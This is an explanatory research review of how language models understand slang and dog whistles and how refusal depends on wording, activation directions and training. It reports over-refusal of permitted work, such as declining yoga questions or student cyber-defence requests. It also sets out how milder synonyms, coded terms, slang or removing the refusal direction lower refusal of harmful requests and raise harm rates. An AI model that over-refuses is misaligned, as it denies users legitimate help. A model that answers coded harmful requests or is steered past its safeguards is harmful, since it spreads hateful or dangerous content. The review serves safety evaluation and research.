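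Newer models still define slang more accurately when given hints. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked four models to define harmless queer slang, using 77 terms and 1,024 example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. They checked 50 answers by hand for each of two models under two kinds of prompt. When the prompt gave only the term and did not call it slang, 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's checked answers and 64% of Llama 4 Scout's were correct. When the prompt called the term queer slang and included an example sentence, Claude reached 100% and Llama 90%, and the rest of Llama's answers were partly correct.

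Many of the mistakes without context were ordinary definitions of words such as "bear". These are weak evidence that a model doesn't know the coded meaning, because a person asked to define "bear" would also describe the animal. The manual check changed both the framing and the sentence at once, so it can't separate their effects. The automatic scores suggest that each helps a little alone. Claude may also have had an advantage, since a memorization test suggested that it had seen more than half of the example sentences in training.

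In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. The models detected coded language best when the prompt included a detailed classification of the ways people encode meaning.

Context can partly make up for not knowing a term. Carpenter and colleagues collected 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same slang words innocently, then replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon, which no model could have learned as a drug term. With the original slang, all four models classified at least 90% of the 160 tweets correctly, so each missed at most 16 of the 80 opioid tweets. With the Pokémon names, they missed about 33 on average, but when they flagged a tweet, they were right about 98% of the time.

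The models could therefore often tell from the rest of a tweet that an unfamiliar word referred to a drug, but they missed about four in ten. They only had to identify the subject, which is easier than saying what the word means. The students in the Discord study, for example, could sometimes tell that a conversation was about illegal trade but not what a particular term in it referred to.

### Knowing a phrase but missing its harmful use

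A model may know the usual meaning of an expression without knowing how people use it to hurt someone. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) examined this in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, using 100 expressions common among people born since 2010. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage a skilled player or mock a bad one. The researchers compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, whose exact versions they did not specify, with 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

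Each model was asked what an expression means, how its meaning varies across gaming, social media and video platforms, and what harmful uses it might have. Scores are percentages, and the models are listed from best to worst at naming harmful uses.

| Group or model | Basic meaning | Variation across platforms | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
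| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The models knew the basic meanings about as well as the parents did, but each scored more than 25 points lower on harmful uses. They identified 66% to 76% of direct risks such as overt bullying, but only 38% to 49% of risks hidden behind slang or humour, and 32% to 42% of risks from expressions that had become harmful over time.

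Young people had also validated the interpretations that Mehta and Giunchiglia used to score the models, so the young group's near-perfect results partly reflect agreement with their own standard. The models had to list possible harmful uses of a bare phrase without seeing a conversation. This may be harder than noticing mockery in an actual exchange, where a losing score or a row of skull emoji reveals it. The models scored low on harmful uses even though they were told in the prompt that the test concerned safety.

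Toxicity classifiers can also miss coded meanings. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap in each with a slur, a dog whistle or an ordinary name for a group. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective API, a Google service that many platforms have used to find abusive comments. Sentences with racist, antisemitic and transphobic dog whistles all received lower average toxicity scores than the same templates with slurs or ordinary group names.

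Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to see a text as toxic, and speakers choose dog whistles so that most readers won't notice the hateful meaning. A low score can therefore accurately predict how most readers would react and still let a hateful message through. This explanation fits slurs less well, yet they also scored lower on average than ordinary group names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that Perspective did not recognize some slurs as referring to groups of people.

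### Results on recent models

There is little evidence about models released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model in these studies, and Denitto and Savoldi tested it only on harmless vocabulary. The most capable models tested on harmful terms are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and they had to sort tweets by subject but not define any terms. No published study appears to have asked a 2026 flagship model to explain a broad set of harmful coded terms.

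A newer model can do worse on some terms. In the test by Carpenter and colleagues, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on "smack" but slightly worse on the fentanyl nickname (an F1 score of 0.943 against 0.972). Current models have probably learned more of the established vocabulary than GPT-3 or GPT-OSS-20B had. If a term was coined after a model's training ended, the model has to infer its meaning from the conversation or look it up. A single short request may provide little context for that inference.

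## Why refusals follow particular words

A model may answer a harmful request even when it understands the coded term in it, because its refusals depend partly on wording. This also makes models refuse harmless questions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model to decline requests such as how to blow up a house, and it also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. If "blow up" can make a model more likely to refuse a harmless request, using a milder phrase in a harmful request might make refusal less likely.

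### A direction for refusal

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a way of changing the numbers that raises some and lowers others, always in the same proportions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a pattern for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

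r = mean activation for harmful instructions − mean activation for harmless instructions

They calculated this difference at every layer, for each formatting token after the user's instruction, and kept the version that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. When they added r to the activations for harmless instructions, the models refused them. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". When they removed the part of the activations that lay along r, the models mostly stopped refusing openly harmful instructions.

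Later work complicates this account. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt that models decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Any two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect of raising refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model declined, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports that refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction but also have separate components.

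We can't tell from these experiments which features of a prompt move the activations towards refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues compared differed in both meaning and wording, so r could reflect either.

### Separating the word from the request

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, designed an experiment to isolate the words. They made 24 pairs, each with an alarming word and a neutral word of the same length in tokens or letters, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass". They then added every word to the end of each of 96 prompts, which gave 2,304 combinations of a prompt and a pair. For each combination they recorded the activations just before the model began its reply and calculated a difference:

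D = activation with the alarming word − activation with the neutral word

Both versions contain the same prompt plus one extra word, so subtracting one from the other cancels out the prompt and the general effect of adding a word.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If a prompt ending in "bomb" gave (5, 3) and the same prompt ending in "garden" gave (2, 2), the difference would be (3, 1). For another prompt, the difference between "illegal" and "compass" might be (1, 1), making the average difference (2, 1). Averaging over all the combinations keeps what the alarming words have in common and cancels what is peculiar to one prompt or word.

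Zhang and colleagues split each difference into four parts:

D = μ + A + B + I

Here μ is the average over all combinations, A is what a particular prompt adds, B is what a particular word adds, and I is what remains for that prompt and word together. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which the researchers developed the method, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the differences at one of the two positions they measured, A for 32%, B for 15% and I for 23%. If each alarming word had moved the activations in its own way, μ would have been close to zero and B would have been large. For 21 of the 24 words, the average difference pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

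Because an average may fit only the data that produced it, the researchers recalculated μ for each test without the prompts or words used in that test. In 95% of the new combinations, the difference still pointed along μ. Larger shifts also tended to come with larger rises in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match in order).

The researchers then changed the activations directly to test whether the shift causes refusals or only accompanies them. They did this in eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, each with its own μ. When they subtracted 1.5 times μ just before the reply to prompts ending in an alarming word, the refusal rate fell by 9 to 28 percentage points, which undid between 41% and 92% of the rise the word had caused. Adding 1.5 times μ to the original prompts, which had no inserted word, raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 points.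 Half the amount had a smaller effect in the same direction, while random vectors of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

The shift along μ is therefore one cause of refusal in these models. Words also affect refusal in other ways, since more than half of the word's effect in the Llama model remained after the subtraction.

### A score for every word

Once a model has a μ, any word can get a score. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 English words for Qwen3.5-4B. They added each word to the end of 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, measured how far the word moved the activations along μ, and averaged the results:

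score of a word = average shift along μ ÷ standard deviation of positions along μ

The standard deviation comes from a large set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, so a score of 1 means the word moves a prompt by about as much as such prompts typically differ from each other.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the highest scores. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of the vocabulary and "hack" higher than 99%. The lowest-scoring words lower refusal, but people seem to be poor at guessing which words these are. The researchers chose 24 words, in six groups, that they expected to reassure the model, including words that suggest permission, teaching or fiction. None of the groups clearly lowered refusal, and one raised it.

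To test whether the scores predicted refusals, the researchers picked 40 words from across the range of scores and added them to new prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Words from the top 1% raised the refusal rate by 37 points, and words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 17. The rank correlation between the scores and the effects was 0.92. For the other seven models, using each model's own scores, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

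A word's score depends on the prompts that surround it, so the scores are not simply a keyword list. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the scoring with 40 plainly innocent prompts, "meth" dropped from the 98th percentile to the 42nd and "gun" from the 98th to the 65th. A drug name can apparently make a model refuse a doubtful request but have little effect on an innocent one.

The scores also differ between models. Agreement with the Qwen3.5-4B ranking ranged from 0.36 to 0.76 across the other models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. A change of wording that affects refusal in one model may have little effect in another.

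### How much one word changes

The researchers added an unrelated alarming word to prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. The effect on refusals varied widely between models. Across the five Qwen models, it mostly grew with size, with refusals rising by 10 points in the smallest and 49 in the largest.

These 130 prompts came from a collection labelled harmful, so refusing more of them wasn't necessarily a mistake, even when the reason was irrelevant. The problem is that the same requests would often have got an answer without the extra word.

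A model can treat an added word as part of the request even when the experimenters consider it unrelated. In a test on 20 ordinary, harmless prompts, ten high-scoring words raised refusal by 37 points, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. If someone asks for a recipe and ends the message with a sexual term, reading the two together is understandable. Tests that add words therefore probably overstate how much vocabulary matters when the request stays the same.

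Replacing a word is a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop.

Synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing, however. GPT-6 Luna, which did not help write the replacements, judged that only 61% of them preserved the request's meaning. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. Among the replacements that both models accepted, refusal still fell by 2 to 16 points, though the largest drop was much smaller than it was across all replacements. This check relied on language models instead of human readers.

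### Harmful requests in milder words

For safety, the more worrying case is a harmful request that a model answers because of its wording. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the word that named the harm in openly harmful prompts, refusal rates fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. They fell by 1 to 10 points when only replacements that both checking models accepted were counted. But the share of replies that a judge model classed as harmful rose by at most 4 points in any of the eight models.

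The way refusals were counted probably explains much of this gap. A reply counted as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined, so a model that steered the user towards something harmless without saying no would count as having answered. Some of the replacement words may also have softened the request enough that a harmless reply was appropriate.

For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the researchers found no ordinary synonym that kept the meaning and had no association with harm. "Self-harm" and "bomb" were among the words they could not replace. Euphemisms and algospeak, which the study did not test, supply innocent-looking replacements for such words, provided that the model understands them.

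Changing the activations gave similar results. When the researchers subtracted three times μ in Qwen3.5-4B, refusal of harmless but alarming-looking prompts fell by 21.5 points from 88.6%, while refusal of openly harmful prompts fell by only 4.1 points from 98.6%. Most of this model's refusals of openly harmful requests evidently don't depend on the added effect of alarming words.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a direct comparison of wording and harm. It sorted prompts by whether the request was harmful and by whether it contained many alarming words, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, refused them at these rates:

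| Request | Alarming words | Mild words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Alarming words made a large difference to the refusal rate for harmless requests and none to the rate for harmful ones. But the rate for harmful requests was already 100% without those words, which may have hidden an effect. In another test with lower refusal rates, the rate for harmful requests was 66% with alarming words and 59% without them, while the rate for harmless requests with alarming words was 12%. Wording had some effect on refusals of harmful requests, but whether a request was harmful mattered far more.

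Vocabulary explains much of over-refusal and, in these tests, a smaller part of the failures on harmful requests. But the mild synonyms still said what the user wanted in words any reader would understand, whereas a coded term may also hide it. This is why a benchmark such as DogBench replaces explicit terms with coded ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, all with open weights and at most 27 billion parameters, and used only English prompts. Large commercial models may depend on vocabulary more or less than these do. Researchers could run the replacement test on closed models because it needs only the models' replies, but calculating μ requires access to the activations.

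### How training ties refusal to wording

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates this sensitivity. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, where they trained models to refuse and checked which harmless requests the models then also refused.

They started mainly with "uncensored" versions of open models, which rarely refuse anything, and fine-tuned them on two kinds of example. Harmful requests came with refusals and benign requests came with helpful answers. The quantity that training tries to make small was:

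L = α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on benign requests)

At α = 1 the model learns only from the refusals. At α = 0.2 the benign examples carry most of the weight.

A harmful request usually contains harmless material too. One of the training requests asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Without the crime, it becomes a question about opening an office filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. Xue and colleagues use the term *refusal triggers* for the harmless material that appeared alongside the alarming words in training, including everyday phrases such as "Can you help me". GPT-4o extracted the triggers, and the researchers kept only those it was willing to answer. They also had it rewrite each trigger in three versions, each further from the original than the last.

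The table gives the share of these harmless requests that an uncensored Llama 3 model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Trained with benign examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosely related | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

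The model had learned to refuse requests that resembled its harmful training examples, even when the harm had been removed. Rewording the requests hardly changed the result, and refusals fell mainly when the content moved away from the training examples. The model had therefore linked refusal to particular words and also to the harmless subject matter that happened to surround the harm.

Commercial developers can also train models much more precisely than this. After training with about 22,000 general-purpose benign examples, the same Llama model refused 96% of primary-school maths problems, which no widely used chatbot does. The experiment shows how the association can form, but its percentages are a poor guide to the strength of that association in a commercial model.

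Replacing the general-purpose examples with 248 benign ones built from the refusal triggers reduced refusals of the maths problems to 1%. But on one set of harmful prompts, the share that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Training the model to treat mentions of cabinets and documents as harmless apparently weakened some of the cues it had used to recognise requests about theft.

The form of the refusal matters as well as the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. A typical reply in such data begins with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. In one version, the researchers kept only the reason.

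XSTest includes harmless questions that look harmful. Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39% of these after training on the usual replies and 71% after training on reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one set and rose from 2% to 6% in another. When the reasons named the particular act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", the model answered 80% of the harmless questions and complied with 4% and 5% of the requests in the two harmful sets.

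Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage models to rely on superficial cues. This fits the design, because a stock refusal is the same whatever the user asked for. A model can produce it by using any feature that separates harmful requests from the rest, including an alarming verb. To give the right reason for refusing, the model has to work out what the request would lead to.

The falling refusal rates for loosely related requests are consistent with mismatched generalization, the idea that models are less likely to refuse requests that look unlike their training examples. But those requests were harmless, and neither study tested whether models fail to refuse harmful requests in slang for the same reason.

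### Security words in real use

People who defend computer systems have to use the vocabulary of people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024.

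The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 security words, such as "exploit" or "payload". That was 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. By task, the models refused 43.8% of requests to tighten a system's security settings, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and none of the requests to analyse logs.

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without security words as equivalent in meaning, but they compared whatever the students wrote, not matched pairs. A student who types "payload" may well be asking about something closer to an attack than a student who doesn't, so the ratio of 2.72 combines the effects of the word and the task.

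The way the researchers detected refusals may also have widened the gap. They searched the replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", either of which could appear in a helpful explanation of malware. In a sample of 200 replies, the search counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Replies to requests with security words may have been wrongly counted as refusals more often, but the published figures don't show whether they were.

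The 11 words account for few of the 291 refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the words, and about 37 of those were refused. The other 250 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, must have followed requests with none of the words.

This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict the main finding. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Using only whether a request contained a security word or a claim of authorization, they scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarize a whole text, they scored 0.827. They infer that models respond to a request's similarity to harmful content rather than to individual keywords. But a word that appears in one request in 20 can't predict most refusals, however strongly it affects the requests that contain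 it. Embeddings also reflect a text's vocabulary, including alarming words outside the list of 11. The comparison therefore rules out a simple rule based on those 11 words, but doesn't show whether the models were responding to meaning or to other words.

Saying that the work was authorized didn't help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the authorized requests without these phrases, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. The hand-picked "permission" words in the vocabulary study also failed, which is consistent with this explanation.

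They also report a refusal rate of 50% for requests with both a security word and a claim of authorization. Their other percentages imply only about ten such requests, so this figure is too uncertain to rely on. Over-refusal affects several groups besides the students, but the evidence about the students is unusual because it comes from real work instead of invented test questions.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

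When a model's decision to refuse depends on a request's wording, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model has also misjudged the harm. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's judgement of harm and its tendency to refuse can be changed separately.

Researchers calculated one direction for harmfulness, from activations at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, from activations at the end of the whole prompt. Adding either one could make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

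The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly", so it changed their judgement of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If that direction worked by making the request seem harmful, it should also have switched the answer. Instead, it seems to make the model more likely to decline without changing its judgement of the request.

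Zhao and colleagues then applied the harmfulness measure to the models' mistakes. The middle column below gives the share of answered harmful requests whose activations were closer to the average harmful request than to the average harmless one. The last column gives the share of refused harmless requests whose activations were closer to the harmless average.

| Model | Answered harmful requests that registered as harmful | Refused harmless requests that registered as harmless |
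|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 54.6% | 91.6% |

"Understood but not acted on" describes nearly all of Llama 2's mistakes on harmful requests, but only a little over half of Llama 3's and Qwen2's. In the remaining 41% and 45%, the harm did not register on this measure, and the model may have missed it. The figures near 50% are not guesswork, because the same measure wrongly marked as harmful only 22% of the harmless requests that Llama 3 refused and 8% of those that Qwen2 refused.

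The explanation fits over-refusal better. In all three models, most of the refused harmless requests had registered as harmless. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill the lights" has probably not misread the request as being about killing someone.

Registering as harmful in this sense is weaker than recognition, which requires the model to state what a term means. The model's activations can lie closer to one average than the other even if it cannot explain the term. The measure also depends on the dividing line, which the researchers placed midway between the two averages, the simplest choice.

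Some rewordings affect whether a request registers as harmful in the model. Among harmful requests that got through because of persuasive rewriting, Zhao and colleagues found that 42% registered as harmful in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2. A coded term could therefore work either by keeping the harm from registering or by failing to trigger a refusal when the harm does register. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that context can give a harmless word a harmful meaning inside the network without triggering a refusal.

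The vocabulary scores seem to reflect refusal rather than the model's judgement of harm. Zhang and colleagues measured μ just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal but not harmfulness. In Qwen3.5-4B, most of the shift along μ also came from later layers, after the network had processed the word. An alarming word may therefore push a model towards refusing without making it judge the request more harmful. Replacing that word with a coded term may remove the push but leave the judgement intact. This remains a hypothesis about coded terms, because neither study used slang or euphemisms or measured both directions on the same prompts.

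## What happens when a coded term replaces an explicit one in a request

Researchers can test whether a coded term changes a model's behaviour by sending the same request twice, once with an explicit word and once with the coded one. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this for hateful language. Its benchmark, DogBench, puts dog whistles and openly offensive words into identical sentences and compares how often the replies are harmful.

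### How DogBench works

Liu and colleagues wrote 50 templates, each a request with a gap for a noun phrase, such as "Create a joke about ..." or "Write an editorial supporting ...". Fourteen ask the model to play a role, 11 ask about opinions, 13 ask for humour and 12 ask for stories. Each template is also labelled as approving of whatever fills the gap, opposing it, or neutral.

The researchers filled the gaps with 223 dog whistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, which gave 11,150 prompts, and with 118 slurs and insults from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words, which gave another 5,900. They tested ten models, none newer than 2025, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the replies. The table gives the harm rates.

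| Model | Dog whistles | Explicit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.59% | 7.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.93% | 4.17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.75% | 4.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.44% | 3.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.78% | 5.80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.99% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.17% | 2.06% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.09% | 3.09% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.69% | 1.54% |
| Phi-4 | 11.76% | 2.53% |

Liu and colleagues report average harm rates of 16.70% for dog whistles and 3.83% for explicit terms, roughly a fourfold difference. These averages leave out Qwen3-32B, apparently by mistake, but including all ten models changes them only slightly, to 17.42% and 3.86%. Every model had a higher harm rate with dog whistles, about three times as high for Llama-3.1-8B and about eight times as high for GPT-OSS-20B.

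Liu and colleagues appear to have scored only part of the benchmark, judging by the published percentages. On the single template used to ask for a term's implicit meaning, three models each have a harm rate of 2.78%, which equals one reply in 36 but doesn't match any whole number of replies out of 223. The other rates also fit 36 dog whistles and 35 explicit terms per template, or about 1,800 and 1,750 replies from each model. With so few terms, a few unusual ones could noticeably change the averages.

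The kind of request made a difference too. These averages again leave out Qwen3-32B.

| Request | Dog whistles | Explicit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Roleplay | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |
| Approving stance | 21.25% | 4.12% |
| Neutral stance | 15.29% | 3.88% |
| Opposing stance | 13.50% | 3.41% |

Humour was the riskiest category on average. Compared with opinion requests, it raised the harm rate by similar amounts for both vocabularies, 9.8 percentage points for dog whistles and 8.7 for explicit terms, so asking for a joke seems to weaken safeguards whether or not the request is coded. With dog whistles, roleplay was riskier than humour for three of the ten models, including both commercial ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

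Approving templates produced more harm than opposing ones, especially with dog whistles. Liu and colleagues infer that supportive framing amplifies the hidden message. For some terms, however, opposing framing conveys that message. An editorial attacking "international bankers", an old antisemitic phrase, can spread the prejudice, while one praising them would not. Because the list contains both kinds of term, the averages measure the effect of framing imprecisely.

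Liu and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with the randomness in its replies switched off. The harm rates for dog whistles changed by at most about two points in any category. But the four rates reported for explicit terms are identical to the main results for Llama-3.1-70B, which looks like a copying error.

### What the judge counted as harm

The judge scored the two sets of prompts on different scales. For explicit terms, it received the reply and the term, and classed the reply as a refusal, harmless or harmful. For dog whistles, it also received the term's hidden meaning and could class a reply as "implicitly harmful", meaning that the reply looks benign but promotes a harmful attitude when read with that meaning. Liu and colleagues counted both implicit and explicit harm as failures.

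Nearly all the harmful answers were implicitly harmful. The one detailed breakdown is for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 24.01% of the dog-whistle prompts, answered 59.21% harmlessly, and gave implicitly harmful answers to 16.45% and explicitly harmful ones to 0.33%. If only openly hostile replies counted, its harm rate would be 0.33% with dog whistles, far below its 5.80% with slurs and insults. That comparison isn't fair either, because the scale for explicit terms also counts replies that "normalize" harmful attitudes. But it shows how much the fourfold difference depends on the scoring.

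A reply can also count as harmful when the model used the term in its ordinary sense. "School choice" is on the list, and most people use it for policies that let parents choose a school. If a model writes an editorial supporting such policies, the judge, which was given the hidden meaning, can class the editorial as implicitly harmful. The same could happen with other terms on the list, such as "religious freedom", "property rights" and "Federal Reserve".

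Liu and colleagues say they excluded widely recognized terms, but some terms on the list have meanings that are no longer hidden. Critics exposed "Willie Horton" long ago, and "soy boy" is an open insult.

Human checkers agreed with the judge on 92.6% of 500 replies, which suggests that the judge applied its instructions much as a person would. The agreement doesn't show whether the instructions were right. Researchers could test them by filling the templates with ordinary phrases, giving the judge an invented hidden meaning for each, and counting how often it rates the replies harmful. They could also have the judge score the replies to real dog whistles without telling it the hidden meaning.

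Liu and colleagues matched the list of explicit terms to the list of dog whistles by target group, such as a religion or race, and not term by term, so the explicit terms are not translations of the dog whistles. A request for an editorial supporting a slur is openly hateful, if it is coherent, but a student might ask for an editorial supporting school choice. A model could reasonably respond to the two requests differently even if it could identify every hidden meaning on the list.

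DogBench is still good evidence that models often write text an in-group could read as support for its views, but it is weaker evidence that disguising a hateful request makes a model four times as likely to do harm.

### Do larger models fail because they understand more?

In the two model families that DogBench tested at different sizes, the larger model had a slightly higher harm rate with dog whistles. The rate was 19.75% for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 16.78% for the 8B version, and 15.99% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 15.09% for the 32B version. The Qwen gap is about 16 replies in 1,800, which could easily be chance. The Llama gap is about 53 replies and harder to dismiss, but it comes from one pair of models and a few dozen terms.

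Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at working out the hidden meaning but still write text that fits it, because safety training hasn't taught them to do otherwise. The study didn't measure whether the models recognized the coded terms, so this explanation is untested. Larger models might refuse less often, or argue more convincingly for whichever side the template assigns, without recognizing more of the terms.

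Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest harm rates, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models partly recognize the harmful intent. The study also uses recognition to explain higher harm rates in other models. Both explanations can be true only if something else, such as safety training, determines how each model responds to what it recognizes.

DogBench already contains most of the data needed to test whether larger models fail because they understand more coded terms. One of its 50 templates reads "Explain the implicit meaning of ...", but the judge scored the replies only for harm, not for accuracy. Researchers could mark each explanation right or wrong, then compare a model's harm rates on the other 49 templates between the terms it explained correctly and those it didn't. If the hypothesis is right, larger models should explain more terms correctly and do more harm with those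 terms. Because the word "implicit" is a hint, this check would probably overstate how many hidden meanings a model notices in an ordinary request.

### Requests rewritten in slang and misspellings

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of harm, with ten unsafe instructions for each of 44 topics, from malware to unqualified medical advice. It also includes 20 altered versions of each of these 440 instructions, including one in slang and one with misspellings, both written by GPT-4. A judge model decided whether each reply gave substantial help with the request, and the *fulfilment rate* is the share of replies that did. The table gives the changes in this rate in percentage points.

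| Model | Original wording | Change with slang | Change with misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +5 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 35% | +9 | +1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 22% | +5 | +8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +1 |
| Gemma (7B) | 18% | −4 | +12 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 35% | −4 | −2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 67% | −11 | +2 |

Slang raised fulfilment in four models, lowered it in three and left one unchanged, for an average rise of about one percentage point. Misspellings raised it by about three points on average. One point is four or five of the 440 requests, so many of these changes could be due to chance. Technical vocabulary raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 points, and by more than slang did in all eight models.

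These results understate the effect a fully coded request might have, because GPT-4 was imitating an informal style, and a request can be full of slang and still name the harm plainly.

Xie and colleagues compared each reply with the original request, not the slang version, and counted any reply that didn't help with the original as a refusal. A model that took a slang word literally and answered an innocent question was therefore scored as refusing. This may explain part of the decline in fulfilment rates for Gemma, Vicuna and Mistral, all small models. DogBench could count the same kind of misreading as harmful.

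A rise in fulfilment is easier to interpret, because a model must have interpreted the slang correctly to help with the original request. The increases for GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 model therefore probably come from requests that the models interpreted correctly and didn't refuse. Judging errors could account for some of the increases, and GPT-4 may have softened some requests when it rewrote them.

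The larger Llama 3 model's fulfilment rate rose more than the smaller one's when requests used slang, as the explanation by Liu and colleagues would predict, but the smaller model's rate rose more when requests used misspellings.

A model that answers a misspelled request is unlikely to have misread it. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked models for the standard form of unconventional spellings. Most models gave the right answer every time, and only one small model scored below 90%. The test used harmless words without a surrounding sentence, but a sentence would normally make the task easier.

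*JBShield* (2025) supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that models can detect harm in jailbreak prompts they still answer, but it didn't test slang either.

### Slang results for later models

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran all 20 SORRY-Bench alterations on 17 systems: nine models, plus four sizes of Qwen3, each tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Slang raised the fulfilment rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more than any other alteration, from 17.0% to 26.1%, or from about 75 of the 440 requests to about 115. Picking the largest of 20 effects tends to exaggerate it a little, but this increase is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

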